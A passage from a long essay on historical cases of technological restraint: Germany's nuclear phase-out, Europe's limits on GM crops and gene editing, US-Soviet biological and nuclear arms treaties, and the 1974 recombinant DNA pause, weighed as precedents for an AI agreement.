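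Jones's account explains why people rich enough to pay for safety would refuse a technology they feared. It does less to explain a policy that seems to have killed more people than it saved. Voters responded to the danger they could picture more easily, which was a reactor accident rather than a slightly higher death rate from coal smoke.

Inglehart's account fits the rise of the Greens, though many of the people who resisted the plant at Wyhl were local farmers and winegrowers protecting their livelihoods. It fits the events of 2022 less well, because German opinion shifted within months, much faster than one generation can replace another. Olson's theory has some support, since some producers profited from the phase-out. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports that the phase-out raised electricity prices and most power companies' earnings. Coal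 miners also had political influence, which helps explain why Germany gave up nuclear power before coal. But the campaign against nuclear power came from protesters and a new party, and the utilities that owned the reactors fought it for years.

Bans on nuclear power have lasted longest in countries that had few plants to reopen. Austria has gone 48 years without starting its plant, and Italy has generated no nuclear power since 1990. Belgium repealed its phase-out law after 22 years, but the repeal alone could not bring back the reactors that had already closed.

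## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants into which scientists have inserted genes, usually from another species. Most GM crops can survive weedkiller or kill the insects that eat them. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996, but European farmers still grow almost none. Europe was rich and had more food than it could sell. Europeans gave up even less by refusing higher yields than Germans did by closing reactors, so this case closely tests whether abundance makes restraint easy.

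### More food than Europe could sell

From the 1970s, European subsidies led farmers to produce more than people would buy, and governments stored the excess, known as "butter mountains" and "wine lakes". From 1993 to 2007 the European Union (EU) made larger cereal growers leave part of their land idle, at first 15%, in return for payments. Genetically modified crops, which promised bigger harvests, therefore had little to offer voters who were already paying farmers to grow less.

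Researchers at the University of Reading (Park and colleagues, 2011) estimated that the restrictions cost EU farmers between €443 million and €929 million a year. That is less than €2 per resident and under 2% of what the EU spent on farm subsidies. The loss was small partly because companies had designed the first GM crops for American farms. Europe grows little soy or cotton, and insect-resistant maize helps only where the corn borer, a caterpillar, does serious damage. A study of Spanish growers found that the maize raised yields by about 12% around Zaragoza but made no clear difference in two other provinces.

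George Gaskell and colleagues (2004) found that Europeans who rejected GM food often did so because they saw no benefit in it, so even a small risk seemed not worth taking. Europeans were much more accepting of GM medicine. Those with diabetes had been injecting insulin made by GM bacteria since the 1980s, with little protest. Jones's exception for technologies that save lives would predict this difference.

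### The halt in approvals and the trade ruling

European shoppers were not hostile to GM food at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a cheap, clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. But in March that year, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people who ate beef. A few months later the first American GM soybeans arrived, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones. Critics warned of "Frankenfoods". DW's *CRISPR gene-editing for crops* (2026) lists allergies, antibiotic resistance, corporate control over farmers and the spread of modified genes to other plants among their fears.

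The EU stopped approving GM crops in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Governments maintained the halt without a law, by declining to vote applications through. It ended in May 2004, when the EU approved imports of a GM sweetcorn.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had by then complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a panel ruled for them in September 2006. *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (Bodansky and Lester, 2007) describes the panel's report as by far the longest in WTO history. The panel found that the halt had caused undue delay. It also ruled against six EU governments' bans on particular GM products because the bans lacked adequate risk assessments (University of Reading, *WTO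 News Item, 29 September 2006*, 2006).

The ruling did little to change what European farmers grew. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and the complainants had never challenged the EU's underlying law, according to the Oakland Institute's summary of the panel's interim report. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. The United States threatened to retaliate but did not, and the US Trade Representative's page *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* still lists the dispute as pending.

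Until 2015, governments needed new scientific evidence of harm to justify a national ban on growing GM crops. An EU law adopted that year let them ban cultivation for other reasons, such as land use, farm policy or the effect on rural society. Within months, seventeen countries had opted out of growing GM crops on all or most of their land, along with Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Belgian region of Wallonia.

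### Votes, labels and supermarkets

A company that wants to sell a GM crop in the EU first needs a safety assessment from the European Food Safety Authority. National governments then vote, and a decision requires the support of at least 55% of them, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. They almost never reach that majority for or against a GM crop, so the decision falls to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission usually approves imports but has been reluctant to approve cultivation. The chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012, and in 2013 the seed company Monsanto said it would withdraw nearly all its applications to grow new GM crops in Europe. The only GM crop that EU farmers may still plant is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998.

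Supermarkets made even legal GM crops hard to sell. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and most of its large competitors soon followed. Since 2004, food has had to carry a label if more than 0.9% of any ingredient is GM. Few shops stocked labelled food, because it would have attracted protesters and saved them very little money.

Supporters and critics of GM crops disagree about why Europe grows so few of them. Puchta (2023), in *Regulation of gene-edited plants in Europe*, blames complex rules that amounted to a ban in most countries. A coalition quoted in *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, published by the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch, credits opposition from consumers and the market. Spain's experience suggests that both matter. Its government allows insect-resistant GM maize, and farmers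 can sell it because it goes into animal feed, where shoppers don't see it. Spain and Portugal grew roughly 50,000 hectares of it in 2023, down from a peak of nearly 150,000 a decade earlier. Farmers worldwide plant more than 200 million hectares of GM crops, about 4,000 times as much.

### Imported feed

The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year to feed its pigs, poultry and cattle. Most comes from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly all soy is GM. The EU requires a label on GM feed, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that eat it.

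European farmers could not easily replace this protein. When the Commission proposed in 2015 to let countries ban GM imports as well as cultivation, the European Parliament rejected the proposal by 577 votes to 75, with many members worried about the supply of feed. Europeans therefore continued to restrict GM cultivation, which cost them little, while still importing GM feed that would have been expensive to give up.

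Morrison (2026), in *Could gene editing open the door to broader GMO acceptance in Europe?*, calls this policy contradictory. It makes sense for people who mainly fear that modified genes will spread through European fields, but much less for those who object to the companies or to heavy use of weedkiller, because European feed buyers support both abroad. The policy may also increase greenhouse gas emissions. Emma Kovak and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the EU grew GM crops as widely as the US does, it would avoid emissions equal to 7.5% of those from EU farming, mainly because higher European yields would reduce the need to clear land elsewhere.

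### Rich and poor countries on both sides

*Contributions of Genome Editing Technologies Towards Improved Nutrition* reports that 29 countries grew GM crops in 2019 and another 43 imported them. Income is a poor predictor of whether a country grew or imported them.

| Place | Income at the time | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Has grown GM crops widely since 1996; they now make up over 90% of its maize, soy and cotton |
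| European Union | High | Grows almost none but imports GM feed |
| Argentina | Middle | Approved GM soy in 1996 |
| Brazil | Middle | Legalised GM soy after farmers had planted it illegally |
| India | Low, then lower-middle | Approved GM cotton in 2002; blocked GM aubergine in 2010 |
| Bangladesh | Low | Approved GM aubergine in 2013 |
| Zambia | Low | Refused GM food aid in 2002 |
| Kenya | Low, then lower-middle | Banned GM imports in 2012; lifted the ban in 2022 |

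Americans are richer than Europeans, yet they embraced GM crops and Europeans refused them. Jones's account implies the opposite, that rich countries would refuse the crops and poorer ones accept them. Both societies were rich enough to refuse, but mad cow disease and the distrust of food regulators that followed it probably do more to explain why only Europeans did.

Restrictions on GM crops were harder to enforce where farmers had more to gain from planting them. In the late 1990s, while GM soy was illegal in Brazil, farmers in the south smuggled in seed from Argentina. By 2003 they had planted so much that the government let them sell the harvest, and a 2005 law gave GM crops a permanent route to legal approval. In India, officials found thousands of hectares of illegal GM cotton in 2001, the year before they approved the crop.

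In 2009, India's regulators approved an aubergine that an Indian company had developed to resist a destructive caterpillar, but the environment minister blocked it after stormy public hearings. Bangladesh, which was poorer, let farmers plant it from 2014. Indians could still buy ordinary aubergines, so a poor country could also refuse a particular crop without giving up much.

Europe's choice also affected countries that sold food to it. In 2002, when nearly three million Zambians needed food aid, their government refused GM maize from the United States, even when milled. It cited health concerns and also feared that farmers would plant whole grain and contaminate crops meant for Europe. In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued that European aid agencies, campaigners and food buyers had persuaded African governments to copy rules suited to countries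 with plenty to eat. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the United States similarly argued to the WTO panel that Europe's halt had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict trade in GM products and impede research.

Exports were at risk, but probably less than governments feared, since much of what African farmers sell to Europe, such as coffee, tea and cocoa, has no commercial GM version. South Africa has grown GM maize for more than two decades and still exports food to Europe. African governments also had their own reasons for caution, including doubts about depending on foreign seed companies. Kenya lifted its GM ban during its worst drought in forty years, but court challenges have since held up planting and imports.

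Mokyr would expect foreign competition to end Europe's long refusal of GM crops. Its persistence is only weak evidence against his account, because European farmers lost so little from it and subsidies protected their incomes. Olson's account has some support. Gregory Graff and David Zilberman (2004) argued that European chemical companies had little reason to fight for GM crops, because they sold pesticides and trailed American firms in the new technology. Producers of organic and "GM-free" food now defend the restrictions, but their industry was much smaller in 1998, so they help explain why the restraint lasted more than why it began.

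### What the crops do

In the best-known review of the farm evidence, which covered 147 studies, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) found that, on average, GM crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and reduced pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, where farmers had lost more of their harvests to insects. Nearly all the reduction in pesticide use came from insect-resistant crops. Crops that tolerate weedkiller mostly saved farmers work, and heavy reliance on one weedkiller helped resistant weeds to spread.

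Some of the strongest evidence is for the Bangladeshi GM aubergine, because researchers randomly assigned which villages received it. Yields rose by 51% and spending on pesticide fell by 37.5%. The long-term results for Indian cotton are disputed. Jonas Kathage and Qaim (2012) found that GM seed raised yields by 24% and profits by 50% between 2002 and 2008. Keshav Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone (2020) attribute most of the national rise in yields to fertiliser and other changes. They also find that farmers now spend more on insecticide than before GM cotton arrived, because pests have adapted.

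In 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that GM foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones, or that GM crops had sped up the long-term rise in American yields. A rich country with modern pesticides and good seed therefore had less to gain from GM crops than worldwide averages suggest.

### The case for precaution

Supporters of restraint argue that whoever releases a new organism should have to show that it is safe. Pollen and seed spread by themselves, so nobody could reliably recall a harmful gene, while a society that waits can still plant later. Supporters also want people to be able to avoid GM food whether or not it is dangerous. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of organic farmers, objects that the EU's new gene-editing law breaches the precautionary principle and severely limits freedom of choice.

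Others worry about corporate power, because patents could leave small breeders dependent on a few large companies. Jan Plagge, president of the organic farming federation IFOAM Organics Europe, urges policymakers to consider "who controls the technologies they choose to deregulate", according to Food Ingredients First's *European Parliament adopts deregulation rules and rejects seed patent amendments* (2026).

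Three decades of widespread use have weakened the health argument against genetically modified crops but have not settled the arguments about choice and control. Someone can accept that a crop is safe to eat and still not want one company to own it. Qaim told DW that policies to protect competition and fair access would address such problems better than a ban.

### The law on gene editing

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen point, without necessarily adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the GM rules. Argentina had exempted varieties without foreign DNA in 2015, and the United States announced a similar policy in 2018.

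The European Parliament gave final approval to looser rules for gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026, by 431 votes to 201. The European Commission says that the rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, these plants remain under the GM rules.

The law divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with up to 20 changes of kinds that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding. Once regulators have verified that a plant qualifies, farmers may grow it like any other crop, without a GM safety assessment. Seed bags will carry a label but food will not, and organic farmers may not use these plants. Category 1 plants are exempt from GM law, so governments can no longer use the 2015 opt-out against them. Category 2 covers all other edited plants, including any designed to tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide.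 These stay under GM law, as do older GM crops, which contain genes from other species.

Competition with the United States and China was one of the main arguments for the change. De Calan (2025), in *EU reaches accord on new generation of genetically modified crops*, reports that the main European farm unions and large seed companies pointed out that both countries already allowed edited crops. China's motive was partly food security. Zhu (2022), in *The future of gene-edited crops in China*, notes that the country imported nearly 100 million tonnes of soybeans a year. Zhu adds that Chinese scientists had recently published more on crop genomics and gene editing than those of any other country. Jessica Polfjärd, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, also raised security, telling Seed World Europe that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had underscored Europe's need to provide for itself.

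These pressures cannot fully explain the law. Twenty-five years of American competition had not led Europe to accept older GM crops, and the Commission had already concluded in April 2021, ten months before the invasion, that the rules did not suit edited plants. Edited plants were easier to defend because many contain no foreign genes. Restrictions on them are also much harder to enforce. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges that laboratories cannot always tell an edit from a natural mutation. Under the old rules, Europe could have stopped its own breeders from using the technique while unknowingly importing plants made with it.

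Slovakia and a group of German organic plant breeders have challenged the law in the EU courts, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. The restrictions on older GM crops remain in place, but Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018, told Morrison that successful use of edited crops could soften European opposition to the older ones.

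## Biological and nuclear weapons treaties between rivals

Giving up a weapon may leave a country vulnerable to a rival that keeps it, a danger European countries did not face when they refused GM crops. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, still agreed to two kinds of restraint that people now cite as precedents for an agreement on AI. They renounced biological weapons under a treaty with no inspections, and they limited their nuclear weapons under treaties that let each side check the other's compliance. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological treaty from the start, but the United States has not gone back to making the weapons. Both sides mostly kept to the nuclear limits, but the treaties ended one by one, and the last expired on 5 February 2026.

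### Nixon's decision

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up all biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Politics prompted the decision. The Vietnam War had sharpened public criticism of the weapons, and the administration felt an urgent need to respond, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001), a collection of declassified records. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected the criticism to grow. Nixon's science adviser urged him to publicise the decision extensively, and Nixon had his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved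 it.

Renunciation was easy because the United States had little military use for biological weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson gave Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, studies arguing that the weapons were very risky and of little use. A panel of presidential science advisers recommended giving them up completely, and Laird wanted to keep only defensive research. Disease acts slowly and unpredictably, so commanders could not plan a battle around it. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, as Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire. Biological weapons might have given poorer countries a cheap substitute for a nuclear deterrent, so a rich nuclear power gained if nobody developed them.

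The renunciation was not quite complete. Nixon's order allowed whatever offensive research was necessary to develop defences, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept a small stock of germs and toxins in violation of the ban. A Senate investigation exposed the stock in 1975.

### A convention without inspectors

Britain, which had already closed its programme, proposed an international ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed a ban on research and on-site inspections from the British draft, according to Leitenberg's written testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids them to develop, produce or keep biological weapons.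 A government that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of 1971, just before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Leitenberg finds that a small circle of senior scientists, a department of the General Staff and arms industry officials kept it going. Olson's theory that small, organised groups get their way at the public's expense fits these people well, although they defended a technology instead of blocking one.

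American deception may have made matters worse. US agencies had been giving the Soviet Union false information about weapons research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they continued to claim through a double agent that the American programme had secretly survived, and they stopped only in 1971. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the Soviet programme suggested that this may have led the Soviets to expand their work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In his later testimony, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both claims could be true. Wampler thinks revelations such as the CIA's secret stock probably also encouraged the Soviets, but the stock came to light four years after they approved the expansion,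 so it can only have confirmed suspicions they already held.

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a military laboratory but could not prove it, and Meselson, among others, found the official story plausible. He and a team of Russian and American researchers could not interview survivors and study health records until after the Soviet Union collapsed. They concluded that the spores had escaped from a secret military facility, as The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported. They published their findings in 1994.

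Defectors exposed the programme as a whole. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory fled to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Internal papers published by Hoffman (2010) record the leadership debating the cover-up.

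Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out talks on how to arrange the visits until the talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. The civilian laboratories had opened because the United States and the European Union paid to convert them to peaceful work, which gave Western governments access that the convention did not provide.

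### Why the United States did not resume

Soviet cheating did not undermine Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons. The United States could still answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and a new American biological stockpile would not have protected anyone from a Soviet attack. Vaccines might have, and the convention allowed research on them. Nixon had also made his decision regardless of what other countries did, so Soviet violations did not automatically reopen it.

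By the time the United States had firm evidence of the Soviet programme, it had little reason to build a similar one. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and pressing its leaders to close their laboratories was cheaper and safer than building new American ones. The American army had destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities in the early 1970s. A 1990 law made developing biological weapons a federal crime, so restarting the American programme would have required Congress to change the law.

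The United States treated chemical weapons differently from biological ones. In 1969 Nixon promised only that the country would not use lethal chemical weapons first, and he kept the existing stock. The United States made no new ones for 18 years, then resumed production in 1987 to counter the Soviet arsenal. It was richer than in 1969 and faced the same rival, but its commanders had always thought chemical weapons more useful in battle than biological ones. No treaty yet banned possessing chemical weapons, which may also have mattered.

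### The convention since 2001

From 1995, members of the convention tried to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that would let them check on one another. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. In International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks might have failed anyway, because other governments were withholding their agreement until they got concessions.

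Mahley's objection had some merit, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Joy raised the same difficulty about inspecting any activity that resembles a permitted one. United Nations inspectors got Iraq to admit to an offensive programme in 1995, but they had sweeping powers that Iraq had accepted after losing a war. No major power would agree to such inspections. Wealth also made verification harder, since a country with a large drug industry has more commercial secrets to protect.

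Almost every country now belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it still has no system for verifying compliance. The United States still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention using AI. A working group has spent almost four years on proposals for a review conference in 2027. At its August 2026 session it made progress on a body to track scientific developments, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Members remained deeply divided over controls on sharing biological materials and technology and had only five negotiating days left.

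### Nuclear limits and how long they lasted

American and Soviet negotiators built the nuclear treaties around things each side could count. Satellites could see missile silos and submarines under construction, so the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and during the 1970s both countries more than doubled the number of warheads they had ready for long-range use. On-site inspection began only in 1988, after Gorbachev dropped the long-standing Soviet objection that inspectors would be spies.

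| Treaty | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | Long-range missile launchers | 1972–77 | It expired, but both sides continued to observe it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against missiles | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew so that it could build more defences |
| SALT II | Long-range missiles and bombers | Never | The US Senate did not vote on it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan; both sides said they would respect its limits, which the United States exceeded in 1986 |
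| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
| START I | Long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | 1994–2009 | It expired |
| START II | Further cuts, and a ban on land-based missiles with several warheads | Never | Russia abandoned it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty |
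| Moscow Treaty | Deployed long-range warheads | 2003–11 | New START replaced it |
| New START | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | 2011–26 | It expired |

The six treaties that took effect lasted a median of 15 years. The two with no end date, on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles, each lasted about 30 years, while the others lasted between 5 and 15. An end date makes a treaty easier to sign because it limits how long a government is bound, but it also means rivals must reach a new agreement by that date, however bad their relations are. *Life After New START* (Albertson, 2025) says that New START's negotiators allowed only one five-year extension because they expected a new treaty to follow. The US and Russian presidents used that extension in 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

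### Counting warheads under New START

The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each country to a total of 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Warheads in storage did not count, so both countries could keep thousands in reserve.

START I had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, however many it really carried. New START counted the actual warheads on missiles, which gave a country credit for removing some but required inspectors to check. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, even though it could carry many more, because bombers did not normally have nuclear weapons on board. A country with 60 bombers therefore used up only 60 of the 1,550 warheads it was allowed, and it could deliver more warheads than its official count.

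Twice a year, each side gave the other a full account of its missiles, bombers and bases. Between these reports, it sent a notice whenever something important changed, such as a missile moving to another base. The two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notices over the life of the treaty. Both also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

Each side could then carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which stayed covered to protect design secrets. The rules allowed flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. A joint commission handled disputes.

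A few random checks can deter a good deal of cheating. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared. A single check would have a 10% chance of finding one. Ten checks in a year would have a 65% chance of finding at least one, and fifty checks over five years more than 99%. This works only at bases the owner has declared. Each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to find hidden sites, and missile silos are much easier to find this way than germ laboratories.

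### Suspension and expiry

The COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and the two sides never restarted them. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. He argued that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine (Isachenkov and Morris, 2026, *The last U.S.-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire*). Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped sharing data, and the United States responded by withholding its own.

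American knowledge of Russian forces deteriorated quickly. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024, and that Russia might have slightly exceeded it. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the range of estimates widens when inspections end. Commanders then plan for the higher figures and ask for more weapons, so poor information could produce a build-up that neither side wanted.

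In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Albertson had already called such an arrangement an "unstable equilibrium", because either side could upset it just by announcing that it was willing to exceed the limits. He also pointed out that inspections could not continue without a treaty, because Russia's secrecy laws would prevent it from sharing the data and the United States would not let Russian officers onto its bases. The United States never formally accepted the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

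### What both sides have done since

According to Lewis and Stein (2026) in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the two governments reportedly had an informal understanding that neither would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. Those six months passed without a new agreement. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the United States wanted a better deal that included China, and that no dialogue was under way. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

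The United States has prepared to deploy more weapons. Congress provided $62 million to reopen missile tubes that the navy had closed on its submarines to comply with New START. By some estimates, the country could deploy another 1,900 warheads from storage within a decade. Russia has even more in reserve. According to *Гатилов*, a Russian state media report (Mamrov, 2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, acknowledged in July that the United States was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads. But he also claimed that the Americans had confirmed they were ready to use their reserve capacity and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons.

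On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no talks on arms limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

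China's growing arsenal is probably the biggest obstacle to a new treaty. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that it could match the United States by 2035. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, wants a modest increase in deployed American warheads to cover the growing number of targets in China. Jane Vaynman, formerly of the State Department, expects Russia and China to respond with their own increases, leaving the United States with the same problem. Mokyr's account would predict this trouble, since China was an outside competitor not bound by any limit. But the American and Russian limits had already lasted a long time, because China's arsenal was too small to matter much to either side.

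### The same questions for both cases

| Question | Biological weapons | Nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | The United States was rich; Soviet income per person was a little over a third as high | The same in 1972; both countries were richer when the last treaty expired |
| Security | Cold War rivals, but nuclear weapons deterred an attack | Each could destroy the other; tension eased from the mid-1980s and returned in the 2010s |
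| Defection pressure | Low for the United States; higher for the Soviet Union, where powerful institutions depended on the programme | Low while each had more weapons than it needed; higher as China's arsenal grew |
| Outside competitors | States outside the convention, and terrorists | Mainly China |
| Enforcement | American law; for other countries, mostly the risk of exposure | The threat that the other side would also build more |
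| Verification | None | Satellites from 1972, with on-site inspections between 1988 and 2020 |
| Duration | 57 years so far for the United States; the Soviet Union never held back | 1972 to 2026, with gaps |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, restraint depends on how quickly each firm learns what the other is doing. This helps explain why the nuclear and biological cases turned out so differently. Satellites could spot a new missile field long before it was finished, but the United States took nearly twenty years to confirm that the Soviet biological programme had expanded. American restraint on biological weapons survived this delay because it never depended on Soviet restraint.

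### Did wealth, safety or military value matter most?

Wealth explains little about which countries gave up these weapons or kept to the treaties. The United States kept to the biological weapons ban while the poorer Soviet Union cheated, but Britain had given up its own biological weapons in the 1950s, when it was much poorer than the United States was when it did the same in 1969. American income per person is now roughly two and a half times what it was in 1972, yet the United States has since left two nuclear treaties and let a third expire. Russia was also richer when it suspended New START than the Soviet Union was when it signed START I in 1991.

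Lack of money may even have encouraged nuclear restraint. By many Western estimates, the Soviet Union spent 15% or more of its national output on its armed forces in the 1980s, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less. A richer Soviet Union could have continued the arms race for longer.

Better relations explain the depth of the nuclear cuts. In the late 1980s each side had more than 10,000 long-range warheads, over six times the New START limit. In autumn 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev quickly made a similar promise. The two governments did this without a treaty or inspections, which they would hardly have dared to do ten years earlier. But Nixon gave up biological weapons and signed the first nuclear limits in the middle of the Cold War, and the Soviet biological programme continued after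 the Cold War ended.

Safety makes a treaty easier to keep, but it could also make restraint seem unnecessary, because a secure country may see little danger in leaving. In 2001 the United States had no rival of equal strength and was on fairly good terms with Russia. That year it rejected the biological protocol and announced it would leave the ABM Treaty, partly because it worried more about missiles from smaller states such as North Korea than about Russia's reaction. Isachenkov and Morris report that Putin responded by ordering a new nuclear-powered cruise missile and underwater drone.

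Low military value, as an explanation for restraint, fits the American decisions best. The United States gave up biological weapons, which its leaders did not expect to use, but resumed making chemical weapons. New START's limits were acceptable because each side could still destroy the other with its remaining weapons. But military value was a matter of judgement, and the American and Soviet governments reached opposite conclusions about much the same biological weapons. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet biological research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme.

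The INF Treaty is the clearest case of rivals giving up weapons they valued. American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and Soviet missiles threatened the cities of Western Europe. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Soviet leaders agreed to give up more than twice as many as the United States because they wanted the American missiles gone.

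## Heritable gene editing and human cloning

A small team in a fertility laboratory could edit a human embryo, whereas only a government could realistically build a nuclear arsenal. Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, and the resulting person can pass the change on to descendants. Reproductive cloning produces a baby with almost the same DNA as an existing person, by moving the nucleus of one of that person's cells into an egg whose nucleus has been removed. Nobody has proved that they have cloned a human, and only one scientist has credibly claimed to have produced edited children.

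### The pause of 1974

Biologists first agreed to hold back from a genetic technique long before they could make heritable edits to human genes or clone people. By the early 1970s they had learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some worried that a modified microbe could escape and spread disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off the experiments that worried them most, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They could not enforce the pause, but no scientist is known to have broken it.

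The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety measures for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this agreement into rules for everyone it funded. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants, but companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow them.

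The NIH rules came under pressure as soon as the research had commercial value. By 1977 several teams were racing to make insulin in bacteria. One, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory because the rules required the strictest containment for human genes. The start-up Genentech won the race by building the gene from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover.

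The NIH relaxed its rules at the start of 1979, and by 1982 most experiments needed no special approval. This was reasonable because scientists had found little sign of the dangers they had feared, although commercial interest also contributed. The original pause had been much easier to keep because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and a seven-month delay did them little harm.

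### Laws, budgets and patents

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. Several states passed full bans, but Congress never did because its members could not agree on whether to also outlaw cloning embryos for research.

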